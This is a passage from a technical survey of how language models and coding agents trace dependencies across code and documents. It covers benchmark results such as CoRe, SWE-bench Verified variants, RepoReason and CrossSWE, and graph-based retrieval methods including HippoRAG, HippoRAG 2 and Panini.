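|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.7 | 84.0% | 50.3% |
| o3 | 92.6 | 72.8% | 42.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.2 | 58.4% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 74.2 | 43.6% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 68.9 | 28.5% | 3.3% |

Every model did better at naming a dependency than at tracing it. Part of the gap comes from guessing, because naming is tested with yes-or-no questions, and a model that always answered "yes" would score about 64. But o3 and Gemini were almost equal on naming and 11 points apart on tracing, so yes-or-no questions can hide a real difference in ability.

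A model can score low on complete lists while missing only a few of the sources. Questions had an average of 4.0 sources for control dependencies, 7.7 for data dependencies and 17.0 for information flow. If a model had an independent 92% chance of finding each source, it would produce complete lists for about 72%, 53% and 24% of the questions. Gemini's actual scores were 75.7%, 49.4% and 26.7%. A small chance of missing each source could therefore account for most of the decline, as in the calculation for long chains in the first section.

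Models also produced fewer correct traces when a function was longer or had more conditions. They had particular trouble when the source appeared after the variable it influenced, as can happen in a loop. Claude 3.7's score for naming dependencies was up to 49.5% lower there. This drop resembles the earlier results on forward references.

### What the four tests isolate

| | RepoReasoner | SWE-QA (Elkoussy and Perez) | DependEval | CoRe |
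|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code the model has to connect | several files | two or three excerpts | several files | lines of one function |
| Source of the answers | running the tests | a small language model | import statements | analysis tool, checked by people |
| Requires simulating the program's state | yes | for some questions | no | no, only possible influences |
| Best result | 69.1% of outputs | 74.4% | about 70% on average | 92.6 F1 for naming, 84.0% for tracing |

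The best scores on three of these tests look similar, but the tests measure different things. RepoReasoner's output questions combine tracing with calculation, so a wrong answer doesn't show which part failed. DependEval removes the calculation, while CoRe removes the need to move between files. Models of that period still made mistakes when either difficulty was removed. The results don't show how much each difficulty adds, because no model was tested on all four under the same conditions.

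### Results from 2026 models

There appear to be no published scores on any of these four tests for models from late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5. The newest results on similar tasks are for models from early 2026.

Li and colleagues asked ten models which functions call which in single-file programs. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 65.8% precision and 81.9% recall. Nine of the ten models had higher recall than precision, the reverse of the pattern in RepoReasoner. The task made omissions less likely because the programs averaged only about 40 to 60 lines and the prompt named every function that made a call. The models' main error was listing calls that were possible but did not happen.

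Some errors were only differences in notation, such as the name used for object creation. Training on 8,454 examples raised the F1 score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 9.5 to 65.1. Such a large gain for a small model suggests that the original scores depended partly on whether a model used the expected format.

*Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?* (Taherkhani, Abdollahi and colleagues, September 2026) introduced a harder test, with 480 questions about what happens when code runs in 12 large Python repositories. The typical question involved 603 function calls across seven files. GPT-5.4, from March 2026, did best of the five models tested, answering 37.7% of questions correctly. On questions about a single run, it scored 69.6% when the path stayed within one function, 25.6% when the path crossed between functions, and 6.8% when the model had to match each use of a variable with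 the line that had set its value.

Exact matching exaggerates these differences, because one mistake in a long list makes the whole answer count as wrong. But many answers were far off. In one case, GPT-5.4 listed 260 links between variables when only 44 occurred, and in another it found about 200 of more than 300 functions that ran. Of 299 wrong answers the researchers examined, 93% contained substantial errors about the program's behavior. In some, the model followed the correct path but reported a value from an earlier pass through a loop.

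The models could open any file in the repository but could not run the code. A coding agent allowed to run tests could record many of these values directly, but it would still have to decide which test to run and which values to record.

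## How coding agents explore a repository

A coding agent has to find the relevant files itself, but it can also run the program. Running it can replace some of the tracing that the models in the previous section had to do by reading.

### Search, read, edit and test

A coding agent works in a loop. The language model writes a command, ordinary software runs it, and the output goes into the model's context before the model writes the next command. *REPOMIRAGE* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides these commands into search, read, edit and test.

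Suppose the tax rate in the original checkout program has to rise from 25% to 30%, so that a price of 100 gives a total of 130. A run might look like this:

| Operation | Command | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search | `grep -rn "def total" .` | `total` is in `checkout.py` |
| Read | `cat checkout.py` | It imports `get_rate` from `pricing` |
| Search | `grep -rn "get_rate" .` | `pricing/regional.py` defines it |
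| Read | `cat pricing/regional.py` | It opens `rates.json` |
| Edit | `sed -i 's/0.25/0.30/' rates.json` | The rate is now 0.30 |
| Test | `python -c "from checkout import total; print(total(100))"` | `130.0` |

If the agent had changed `rates_old.json` instead, the test would still have printed 125, a sign that it had followed the wrong link.

An agent can also run code to find a link. This command prints the name of the module that defines `get_rate`:

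```
python -c "from checkout import get_rate; print(get_rate.__module__)"
```

The output is `pricing.regional`, so the agent doesn't have to trace the re-export in `pricing/__init__.py`.

However, a run covers only one set of inputs. In the larger version of the program, an ordinary purchase never calls the method for tax-exempt customers. A correct result also doesn't prove that the change is in the right place. The agent could write 0.30 directly into `checkout.py` and pass the test, but later changes to `rates.json` would have no effect.

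Results depend on both the model and the software around it. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) divides this software into three layers: control of each step, available tools, and management of context and memory. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports that scores on that benchmark rose significantly in February 2026, when Epoch upgraded its agent software, test environments and token limits.

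### Most solved issues need few files

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024, contains 500 real issues from 12 Python repositories. The agent gets the text of an issue and the repository as it was before the fix. It must make the tests for that issue pass without breaking tests that passed before. Simon Willison counted 231 issues from the web framework Django and 75 from the mathematics library SymPy.

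Agents usually solve these issues without reading much of the repository. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5 read only one file in 53.8% of the cases it solved, and at most three in 88.0%. DeepSeek-V3.2 read more, but still at most three files in 55.7% of the cases it solved.

One reason is that more than 80% of the issues need changes to only one file, according to earlier work that Li and colleagues cite. Another study they cite found that models could name the faulty file with up to 76% accuracy without seeing the repository's structure. The issue text may reveal the file, or the model may remember the repository from training. In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI says that the benchmark is increasingly contaminated by training data and that some of its tests are flawed, and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead.

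GPT-5 read an average of 2.15 files in the cases it solved, compared with 2.83 overall. Its 65% success rate implies an average of about 4.1 files in the cases it failed. Harder issues probably lead to more reading, so a long search may reflect difficulty rather than cause failure.

### The same issues in altered repositories

To test whether agents could still solve the issues when they had to connect more files, Li and colleagues altered the repositories in three ways:

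- **Longer import chains:** An import such as `json` passes through four extra files before it reaches the real library.
- **Disguised target files:** The file that needs fixing gets a random name. A folder with the old name loads it, and near-copies that never run sit nearby as distractors.
- **Relocated constants:** Fixed values move from the code into separate JSON files.

After all three changes, `pricing/regional.py` from the checkout program might look like this:

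```
# pricing/regional/__init__.py   (loads pricing/amber_fox.py)

# pricing/amber_fox.py           (the real code)
from proxy_a import dep_1 as _m  # four proxy files lead to json
_v = _m.load(open("dependency_1.json"))
def get_rate():
    with open(_v["k1"]) as f:
        return _m.load(f)[_v["k2"]]

# pricing/amber_owl.py           (a near-copy that never runs)
```

The program still gives a total of 125. Li and colleagues used the benchmark's own tests to check that the altered repositories behaved as before and that the correct fix still worked.

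They then ran eight models from 2025 and early 2026 with mini-SWE-agent, a simple agent that uses only shell commands. The table also includes a second set of tasks, explained in the next part.

| Model | Issues solved, original | Issues solved, altered | New tasks solved | Files read, original | Files read, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.4% | 18.2% | 3.4% | 1.7 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 49.0% | 27.6% | 2.8 | 7.0 |
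| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.6% | 54.4% | 41.4% | 17.3 | 24.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.2% | 63.2% | 28.2% | 2.2 | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.0% | 52.0% | 39.8% | 4.7 | 14.3 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 78.2% | 65.4% | 14.8% | 2.2 | 6.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 69.2% | 42.6% | 22.6% | 4.7 | 26.9 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 67.8% | 53.4% | 24.2% | 2.5 | 11.9 |
| Average | 66.80% | 49.78% | 25.25% | 4.77 | 13.24 |

The models solved about a quarter fewer issues while reading nearly three times as many files. Each of the three changes lowered success on its own, and together they lowered it further. Models that already read many files in the original repositories were not clearly protected from the drop. Gemini 3.1 Pro read 17 files per issue there and GPT-5 read about three, but their success rates fell by similar amounts, 23% and 25%.

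The issues and tests stayed the same, so the drop is real. But the changes did more than spread information across files. An example in the paper imports `dep_ko4r22` under the name `_lll_reit`, which hides both what the library is and where it is. Renaming a file also means that remembering where Django keeps its form code no longer helps. The drop therefore reflects trouble following links, the loss of meaningful names and the loss of memorized locations. Long chains of randomly named files are also rare in real software, where a re-export usually has an informative name, as in the checkout program.

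Newer models score about 95% on the unmodified benchmark, so the 66.80% baseline is out of date. Li and colleagues did not test these models on the altered repositories. Such a test could help show how much of the improvement depends on familiar names and locations.

### Four tasks built from the alterations

For the second set of tasks, Li and colleagues used each of the 500 issues once, in one of four task types:

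| Task | What the agent has to do | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-file issue | Fix an original issue that needs changes to several files | 17.86% |
| Import chain | Restore missing links in the chains of proxy files | 17.19% |
| Disguised target | Find the real file among near-copies and reconnect it | 28.26% |
| Missing constants | Match values in the JSON files with their deleted names | 33.94% |

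The eight models averaged 25.3% over all 500 tasks. Li and colleagues compare this with the 66.8% the models scored on the original issues, and conclude that success on those issues does not imply an ability to reason across a repository. The two scores are not directly comparable, because about six in seven of the tasks no longer ask the agent to fix an issue. It may instead have to work out which deleted name belongs to a given number.

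The multi-file issues can be compared directly, and average success on them fell from 34.8% in the original repositories to 17.9% in the altered ones. Success over all issues also fell by about 17 points, but that was a quarter of the original rate, compared with half for the multi-file issues. Hard-to-follow links may therefore hurt agents more on issues that need coordinated changes, although this is based on only 70 issues.

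The disguised-target task also tests more than tracing. It removes the reference to the real file and leaves no other link that identifies it, so the agent has to compare candidates that may differ only in a reversed condition, and run them to see which one works. The ranking of the models changed accordingly, with MiniMax-M2.7 falling from first on the original issues to seventh on the new tasks.

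### Reading more without organizing it

Li and colleagues attribute the failures to "exploration drift", in which agents open more files but do not organize what they find well enough to act on it. In the altered repositories, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 spent a larger share of each run exploring before their first edit. After a search or read command, they were also more likely to explore again and less likely to edit.

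This pattern would appear even in an agent that organized everything perfectly. If an agent explores for four steps and then edits, one in four exploration steps is followed by an edit. If it has to read three times as much in the altered repository, the share falls to one in 12. Comparing successful and failed runs in the same altered repositories would give better evidence of drift.

An experiment with hints supports the explanation more directly. Li and colleagues told the agents how the repositories had been altered, but not which files to change. For example, they told the agents that files whose names start with `proxy_` form a four-layer chain leading to a Python library. With the hints, GPT-5's success rate rose from 11.1% to 81.9% on import chains, from 35.9% to 60.6% on disguised targets and from 36.8% to 61.8% on missing constants.

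GPT-5 could evidently trace most of the chains once it knew how they worked. The researchers conclude that its main problem was working out the structure from the files it had read. But the hint also explained an artificial scheme that the model had no reason to expect. Without the hint, GPT-5 may have failed because it could not guess the scheme's purpose, and it might still be able to work out the structure of an ordinary design.

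RepoAnchor, the method that Li and colleagues propose, separates exploration from editing:

1. One agent explores the repository without editing it. It writes a summary of the relevant files, which files use which, the evidence from running the code, and anything still unclear.
2. Another agent reads this summary, checks doubtful points and makes the change.

RepoAnchor improved results on all four task types for each of the four models tested. On multi-file issues, it helped more than the hints did, perhaps because the summary describes the particular repository. However, the gains don't isolate the effect of mapping the structure first. The exploring agent is also told not to trust filenames and to base its conclusions on running the code, which is useful advice in a repository full of decoys, and the method uses two agent runs instead of one.

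### Maps of a codebase

In *Theory of Code Space*, Sapunov (2026) tested agents' knowledge of a repository's structure by having them map its files and the links between them. The agents explored generated Python programs of 27 to 30 files with uninformative names such as `mod_a.py`. They had 20 actions, such as opening a file or searching for a word, and had to produce a map after every three.

About two thirds of the links were imports. The rest were function calls, data flows, and connections that a configuration file sets up at runtime. GPT-5.3-Codex produced the most accurate maps, with an F1 score of 67.6, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 66.4. A simple program that opened configuration files first and then followed imports scored 57.7, higher than any of the four Gemini models tested.

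GPT-5.3-Codex found 69% of the imports and all the configuration links, but only 15% of the function calls. Strict scoring may explain some of the missing links, since a model got no credit for naming the right function instead of only its file. The limit on actions also mattered, since the agents typically opened only about half of the files.

Sapunov varied how two of the models received the code and whether they kept their earlier maps:

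| Condition | GPT-5.3-Codex, F1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Explores and keeps earlier maps in context | 67.6 | 46.9 |
| Explores and writes one map at the end | 53.8 | 48.0 |
| Receives every file at once and writes one map | 45.7 | 69.6 |
| Receives well-chosen files one at a time, with regular maps | 73.7 | 64.1 |

Keeping a written map raised GPT-5.3-Codex's score by 14 points, which fits the idea behind RepoAnchor, but it made almost no difference to Gemini's map of the links. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 12 correct links between one map and the next, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash lost none in any run.

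Sapunov reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 22 points higher when it explored the files than when it received them all at once, and suggests that the full program overloaded it. But most of that difference may arise because the exploring agent wrote several maps and could build on them, while the model with all the files wrote only one. When both wrote one map, exploring was ahead by eight points, a small difference given how much scores varied between the three programs. The number of maps does not explain Gemini's 22-point advantage from receiving every file, which remains when both versions write one map.

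Each program also had 15 or 16 planted design rules, such as a ban on one module importing another directly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 77.8 F1 at finding them and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 73.9. Every model had scored zero before the instructions were revised to define each field of the answer and give examples. In a post about the study, *Do Code Agents Actually Understand the Code They're Working With?*, Sapunov attributes the zeros to a gap in the prompt rather than a lack of ability. The remaining scores are preliminary because each model explored each of the three programs only once.

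### Combining many sources

Li, Su and Lyu (2026), in *From Laboratory to Real-World Applications*, tried to identify what makes code hard to trace. Their benchmark, RepoReason, hides the expected value in a software test, much like RepoReasoner in the previous section. In RepoReason, though, the agent has to find the relevant code itself. It can search and read the repository but can't run anything, since running the test would reveal the answer.

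The 2,492 questions come from seven Python libraries that range from 1,200 to 776,000 lines of code. In one simple question, the code creates a cache with room for two items and adds two, and the model must give the cache's length. Most questions are harder. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 67.0% correctly, the best result of five models from 2025, and GPT-5.2 answered 56.9%. On the questions labeled hard, they scored 47.4% and 30.9%, respectively.

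As in RepoReasoner, the researchers changed the test inputs to limit memorization. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 73.2% on the original tests and 61.0% on the changed ones. Harder inputs could again explain part of the drop.

For each question, the researchers worked backward from the hidden value through the recorded run to find the code that had affected it. They then calculated three measures:

- **Lines to read:** the total length of the functions involved.
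- **Steps to simulate:** the number of relevant statements that ran, with repeats counted each time.
- **Sources to combine:** the number of variables that the relevant code reads but does not set.

For example, take a function that contains only this code:

```
total = 0
for price in prices:
    total = total + price * (1 + rate)
```

With 100 prices, it has three lines to read, about 200 steps to simulate and two sources to combine, `prices` and `rate`.

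Accuracy fell as each measure rose. Li, Su and Lyu describe a sharp decline past 600 lines and another past 100 steps. With more than 20 sources, every model except Claude fell below 40%. They present the declines past 600 lines and 100 steps as curves, and the figures behind them are correlations, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 a perfect decline:

| Measure | Average per question | Correlation with accuracy, five models | GPT-5.2, with the other two measures held constant |
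|---|---|---|---|
| Lines to read | 394 | −0.13 to −0.19 | −0.004 |
| Steps to simulate | 94 | −0.12 to −0.16 | −0.021 |
| Sources to combine | 8.3 | −0.16 to −0.23 | −0.127 |

The last column is the main evidence that the number of sources matters most. Longer code tends to have more steps and more sources, but when the number of sources is held constant, length and steps have almost no linear relationship with GPT-5.2's accuracy. The thresholds of 600 lines and 100 steps are therefore weak evidence of separate limits on reading and simulation, though there could still be a sudden drop at 600 lines, which a linear correlation would capture poorly.

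Even the number of sources only weakly predicts whether GPT-5.2 will answer a given question correctly. The correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in correctness. Some of that correlation could also come from the type of code. SymPy supplied 1,000 of the questions, and all five models did worst on them. If SymPy questions also combine more sources, the correlation partly reflects difficulty with symbolic mathematics.

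The failures that Li, Su and Lyu examined in detail fit their explanation. In one, the agent had to list the paths of at most two links through a network. It reconstructed the network and found paths, but included some with three and four links. It had found the separate pieces of information but left out the limit when it combined them.

### Questions about design

Developers ask why a program behaves as it does or which part they should change, and these questions lack the exact answers that software tests have. *RepoProbe* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 500 of them from discussions on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The questions come from 50 repositories created since 2024, which average about 1,200 files each. The researchers tested 20 models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and graded each answer against a checklist of facts from the reply that the developers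 had accepted.

GPT-5.2 scored highest at 62.7%, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 62.1%. GPT-5.2 answered 26.0% of the questions perfectly. It earned 84.7% of the points for clarity but only 60.3% for technical facts, so its explanations were often clear but incomplete or wrong.

A language model sorted the answers that scored below 60% by their main fault. These are the averages for GPT-5.2, a Claude model and Gemini 3 Pro:

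| Main fault | Share of low-scoring answers |
|---|---|
| Found the code but misinterpreted it | 32.7% |
| Gave a vague or incomplete explanation | 28.2% |
| Did not find the relevant files | 18.9% |
| Proposed changes without understanding the design | 15.8% |
| Referred to things that don't exist | 3.7% |

By this count, failure to find the files caused fewer than one in five poor answers. The categories can overlap, though, since an incomplete explanation may also come from a file the agent never opened. The researchers checked by hand only the "edit bias" cases, in which the model proposed changes too early.

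The paper's main example of edit bias does not clearly fit the name. A user wanted a setting for the location of log files because the program crashed on Windows. GPT-5.2 explained how to add the setting, but the program crashed because creating a symbolic link, a kind of file shortcut, required special permission. The maintainer fixed this by copying the file instead. Both answers change the code, so the model's mistake was failing to trace the crash to its cause.

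Yang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the checklists and grade the answers. Their method gave more consistent scores than an overall rating, but a checklist can still be incomplete, so an answer can lose points for a correct solution that the original developers did not mention.

### Changes that span repositories

A change in one repository can require a matching change in another. *CrossSWE* (Chen, Shi et al., 2026) collects 171 real tasks of this kind, nearly all involving two repositories. In one task, logins failed because a login service combined several cookies into a single header. The fix required the login service to keep the cookies as a list and the gateway that received them to send each one separately.

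To confirm that every task needed both changes, the researchers applied the original developers' fixes in every combination. They kept a task only if its tests failed whenever a fix was missing and passed when all were applied. This is better evidence of a required connection than the number of files an agent reads.

GPT-6.1 Sol solved 58.5% of the tasks, the most of five models from 2026. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 52.6% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 50.3%. The study did not include larger models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5. More exploration again did not mean more success. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 33 steps per task, while Qwen3.8-Flash-Next averaged 182 and solved 45.0%.

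The researchers also created versions of the two-repository tasks in which the agent had to change only one side. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 64.6% of these, six points more than when it had to change both, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 61.8%, nine points more. Coordinating the two changes therefore added some difficulty, but GPT-6.1 Sol still failed more than a third of the tasks that didn't require it.

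Chen and colleagues nevertheless classify 44.2% of GPT-6.1 Sol's failures as inconsistencies between repositories. Only about 15% of failures disappeared when the agent no longer had to change both repositories, far fewer than expected if that requirement had caused all the inconsistencies. One explanation is that an agent can misread the format the other repository expects even when it has to change only one. The category also includes related build failures, not just poorly coordinated edits.

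## Knowledge graphs and code graphs built in advance

Iterative retrieval finds a bridge entity only after a question arrives, one search at a time. A system can instead record the links between documents or files when it indexes them. To answer a question about Halden Bridge, it can then follow a stored link to Clara Voss and another to Elmsted, without a model having to write a query that names either one. The links form a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges. Ordinary software can compute most of the edges for code, but a language model usually has to extract them from text, which costs money and introduces errors.

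### From passages to triples

Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *HippoRAG*, introduced a widely copied design. It prepares the graph in four steps:

1. A language model lists the names in each passage, then writes the passage's facts as triples of subject, relation and object.
2. Each subject and object becomes a node, and each triple becomes an edge.
3. An embedding model compares the nodes and adds an edge between any two with a similarity above 0.8. This can connect "Clara Voss" with "C. Voss".
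4. The system records how often each node appears in each passage.

The Halden documents would produce these triples, among others:

```
A: (Halden Bridge, has architect, Clara Voss)
B: (Clara Voss, born in, Elmsted)
C: (Elmsted, has mayor, Peter Lund)
```

When a question arrives, the language model extracts its named entities, here only "Halden Bridge". The system finds the closest node for each entity and spreads weight through the graph from those nodes. It scores each passage by the total weight of the nodes the passage contains, then gives the highest-scoring passages to the answering model. This takes one search, however many hops the question has.

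### Personalized PageRank

The method for spreading weight is personalized PageRank, a variant of the algorithm that Google first used to rank web pages. Imagine someone walking at random along the edges who regularly jumps back to the starting node. *Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations* (2025) describes a node's weight as the long-run probability of finding the walker there. The system calculates the weights by repeating one update:

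$$w^{(t+1)} = c\,s + (1-c)\,P\,w^{(t)}$$

Here $w^{(t)}$ lists the weights after $t$ updates, $s$ puts all the weight on the question's entities, and $c$ is the probability of jumping back. $P$ divides each node's weight equally among its neighbors. HippoRAG sets $c$ to 0.5. With only the three triples above, and with edges that work in both directions, the weights develop as follows:

| Update | Halden Bridge | Clara Voss | Elmsted | Peter Lund |
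|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Final | 0.578 | 0.311 | 0.089 | 0.022 |

In the first update, half the weight returns to Halden Bridge and half moves to its only neighbor, Clara Voss. In the second, Voss's 0.5 splits evenly between the bridge and Elmsted, and Elmsted's 0.25 is then halved to 0.125. Document C contains Elmsted and Peter Lund, so its final score is 0.111. The 500 other town pages have no connection to the bridge, so they score zero. Elmsted's page ranks third even though the question never mentions Elmsted.

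The example also shows two weaknesses. Weight decreases with each hop, so any passage that mentions Halden Bridge scores at least 0.578, about five times as much as Document C. A few more pages about the bridge would push Document C out of the top five. PageRank ignores what the edges mean. If Voss had edges to ten buildings and three prizes, each would get the same share of her weight as her birthplace, although the question is only about the birthplace. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues suggest, as a future improvement, letting the relations guide the search.

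### Recall against plain embedding search

HippoRAG was ahead of the embedding models of its time on MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA, but a stronger embedding model then overtook it on MuSiQue. In response, Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *From RAG to Memory*, presented HippoRAG 2. The table gives recall in the top five passages, with 1,000 questions from each set:

| Search method | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA |
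|---|---|---|---|
| ColBERTv2, a multi-vector model | 49.2% | 68.2% | 79.3% |
| HippoRAG with ColBERTv2 | 51.9% | 89.1% | 77.7% |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 69.7% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| HippoRAG with NV-Embed-v2 | 53.2% | 90.4% | 77.3% |
| HippoRAG 2 with NV-Embed-v2 | 74.7% | 90.4% | 96.3% |

The gain on 2WikiMultihopQA is large partly because its questions come from Wikidata facts. Those facts are triples, so a graph of triples suits the questions unusually well. On this dataset, the original HippoRAG found every gold passage for 75.7% of questions, against 37.1% for ColBERTv2. On MuSiQue, whose questions have more varied wording, HippoRAG did so for 22.4% and ColBERTv2 for 16.1%.

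The better embedding model barely helped the original HippoRAG because the system uses embeddings only to match names. HippoRAG 2 makes three changes that bring more of the text into the search:

- **Passages become nodes.** Each passage has an edge to every phrase extracted from it, and all passages receive a little starting weight according to their similarity to the question.
- **The whole question selects the starting points.** The system compares the question's embedding with those of the triples, so "architect of Halden Bridge" can match the triple about Clara Voss directly.
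- **A language model filters the matches.** It reads the five best triples and discards those that look irrelevant.

Matching the question to triples mattered most for HippoRAG 2's recall on MuSiQue. Recall fell to 53.8% when the system went back to matching only names, compared with 63.7% without the passage nodes and 73.0% without the filter.

Gains in recall led to smaller gains in answer F1. With Llama 3.3 70B as the answering model, replacing NV-Embed-v2 with HippoRAG 2 raised F1 from 45.7 to 48.6 on MuSiQue, from 61.5 to 71.0 on 2WikiMultihopQA, and only from 75.3 to 75.5 on HotpotQA.

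### Missing facts and failed searches

A graph can contain only the links that the language model extracted. In the 2024 paper, GPT-3.5 Turbo found 55% of 239 facts from 20 MuSiQue passages, and 68% of the triples it wrote were correct. Its F1 score was 71.8 on the ten shortest passages but only 53.9 on the ten longest. It missed the end date of the Mexican–American War, which was needed to answer one of the questions.

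Facts missing from the graph do the most damage when the system gives the answering model triples without the original text. Han, Shomer and colleagues (2025) found in *RAG vs. GraphRAG* that only about 66% of the correct answers to HotpotQA questions appeared anywhere in a graph extracted by GPT-4o-mini. HippoRAG is less exposed to this problem because it returns whole passages, so a fact missing from the graph can still reach the model if another link leads to its passage.

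Extraction caused 28 of 100 MuSiQue errors by the original HippoRAG. Another 48 came from reducing the question to its named entities. For example, for a question about when a browser's version for Windows 8 became available, the system searched from "Windows 8" alone. In the other 24, the starting nodes and triples were adequate, but PageRank ranked the wrong passages highest.

In HippoRAG 2, the problem moved to later steps. Among 100 questions for which it missed some evidence, the initial matches contained no phrase from a gold passage in seven cases. After a language model filtered the matches, the number rose to 26, so the filter removed every useful starting phrase in 19 cases. In half of the 100 questions, at least half of the starting phrases appeared in gold passages, but spreading weight through the graph still failed to retrieve all the evidence.

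### Cost and updating

Building a graph saves money only if it is used for enough questions. In 2024, HippoRAG took about an hour and $15 to index 10,000 passages with GPT-3.5 Turbo, while plain embedding took seven minutes. Each 1,000 questions then cost about $0.10, compared with $1 to $3 for IRCoT, which searches repeatedly. At those prices, the savings covered the cost of indexing after roughly 5,000 to 17,000 questions. Cheaper models have since lowered that threshold. HippoRAG 2 indexed the 11,656 MuSiQue passages with GPT-4o-mini for less than $2.

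Later designs can also use more tokens per question. On LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, Han and colleagues counted 17.4 million tokens for HippoRAG 2 and 4.9 million for plain retrieval. Indexing used 1.4 million of HippoRAG 2's tokens, while language-model calls during retrieval used 11.3 million. HippoRAG 2 scored 52.5% overall, compared with 51.1% for plain retrieval.

New passages are easy to add because HippoRAG only has to extract their triples and connect them to existing nodes. Methods that summarize many documents have to redo the affected summaries. Changed facts are harder to handle. If Elmsted elects a new mayor, a system that only adds edges will connect the town to both mayors. It has to record which passage each edge came from to remove the edge to the old mayor.

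### Panini

Panini, the system that Rajesh and colleagues compared with repeated search, stores facts as short question-answer pairs. From Document B, it might store "Where was Clara Voss born?" with the answer "Elmsted", along with the reverse question. It stores links between pairs within each document but not across documents, so replacing one document leaves the rest of the index unchanged.

To answer a question, a language model first splits it into single-hop questions. The system then searches for matching pairs and inserts each answer into the next question. A reranker scores every match, and the system keeps the five best chains in case the top match is wrong. A chain's score is the geometric mean of its matches:

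$$\text{score} = (s_1 s_2 \cdots s_t)^{1/t}$$

In the paper's example, someone asks when Lothair II's mother died. The search finds two candidates for the mother, Ermengarde of Tours (score 0.92) and Ermengarde of Hesbaye (0.78), and follows both. Their best second-hop matches score 0.94 and 0.93, which gives the chains scores of 0.93 and 0.85, so Ermengarde of Tours, the correct mother, still ranks first.

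Panini retrieves iteratively from a prepared index, with no language-model calls between hops. Because it plans all the hops in advance, it probably depends on questions whose wording reveals the chain of hops, as those in MuSiQue do.

Panini averaged 56.1 F1 on six question sets, compared with 53.3 for HippoRAG 2 and 50.6 for NV-Embed-v2. It gave the answering model about 320 tokens per question, less than half as many as plain retrieval did. However, the comparison favors Panini. HippoRAG 2's scores exactly match those its developers published with GPT-4o-mini, while Panini used the newer GPT-4.1-mini to build its index, the larger GPT-4o to split questions, and a commercial reranker. Rajesh and colleagues report that Panini still beat all the other systems when an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, built the index.

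The clearest benefit appeared on questions whose evidence was missing. The researchers sorted the MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA questions into answerable and unanswerable ones, using language models and a manual review, and told every system to decline when the evidence was insufficient:

| System | MuSiQue, answerable (F1) | MuSiQue, correctly declined | 2Wiki, answerable (F1) | 2Wiki, correctly declined |
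|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 35.0 | 78.4% | 37.9 | 79.8% |
| Qwen3 embeddings with reranker | 59.7 | 62.8% | 63.8 | 67.7% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 63.6 | 50.3% | 81.5 | 66.7% |
| Panini | 75.0 | 72.6% | 84.8 | 73.1% |

With BM25 retrieval, the system often declined to answer because it rarely found the evidence. HippoRAG 2 found more evidence but still answered about half of the unanswerable MuSiQue questions, perhaps because its graph supplied passages closely related to the missing fact. Panini's short facts leave less related text to guess from.

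The researchers also replaced Search-R1's BM25 search with Panini's index, without retraining the agent. The agent's average F1 rose from about 47 to 49.4. Some of this gain may come from embedding search, which Search-R1 did not have before.

### The Wiki Foundation Model

*WFM* (Dong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) replaces PageRank with a trained network, the Wiki Foundation Model, which works on a graph of entities and full passages. Each node repeatedly collects information from its neighbors, and attention weights determine how much each neighbor contributes. Unlike PageRank, the network can learn to treat "born in" differently from "opened in". A language model then checks the retrieved passages and can search again, up to four rounds in total.

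In the paper's tables, this system scores higher than HippoRAG 2 on all three multi-hop sets, but none of the benchmark scores can be treated as a measurement. The implementation section describes some entries as "constructed planning values" that "require validation with measured runs", but does not identify which ones.

### Graphs and plain retrieval under matched conditions

Developers of graph systems usually run the comparisons with plain retrieval themselves, and the results depend heavily on how they set up the competing systems. In the HippoRAG 2 paper, for example, a graph system called LightRAG scored 1.6 F1 on MuSiQue, while the same answering model scored 26.1 with no documents, so the low score reflects the setup more than the use of graphs.

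Han and colleagues gave each method the same passages of about 256 tokens, the same embedding model and the same answering model, Llama 3.1 8B. They used GPT-4o-mini to build the graphs. Their tests included Natural Questions, which is single-hop, and MultiHop-RAG, which has some questions about the order of events and some that the documents don't answer. One of the graph methods groups related entities into communities and summarizes each community. Its local search uses an entity's neighbors and detailed summaries, while its global search uses only the broadest summaries.

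| Method | Natural Questions, F1 | HotpotQA, F1 | MultiHop-RAG, all | MultiHop-RAG, order of events | MultiHop-RAG, no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 64.8 | 60.0 | 67.0% | 30.7% | 96.0% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 70.3% | 49.9% | 85.7% |
| Communities, local search | 63.0 | 61.7 | 69.0% | 50.6% | 80.1% |
| Communities, global search | 54.5 | 45.2 | 64.4% | 53.3% | 19.3% |
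| Triples without text | 34.3 | 25.0 | 41.2% | 18.7% | 98.7% |

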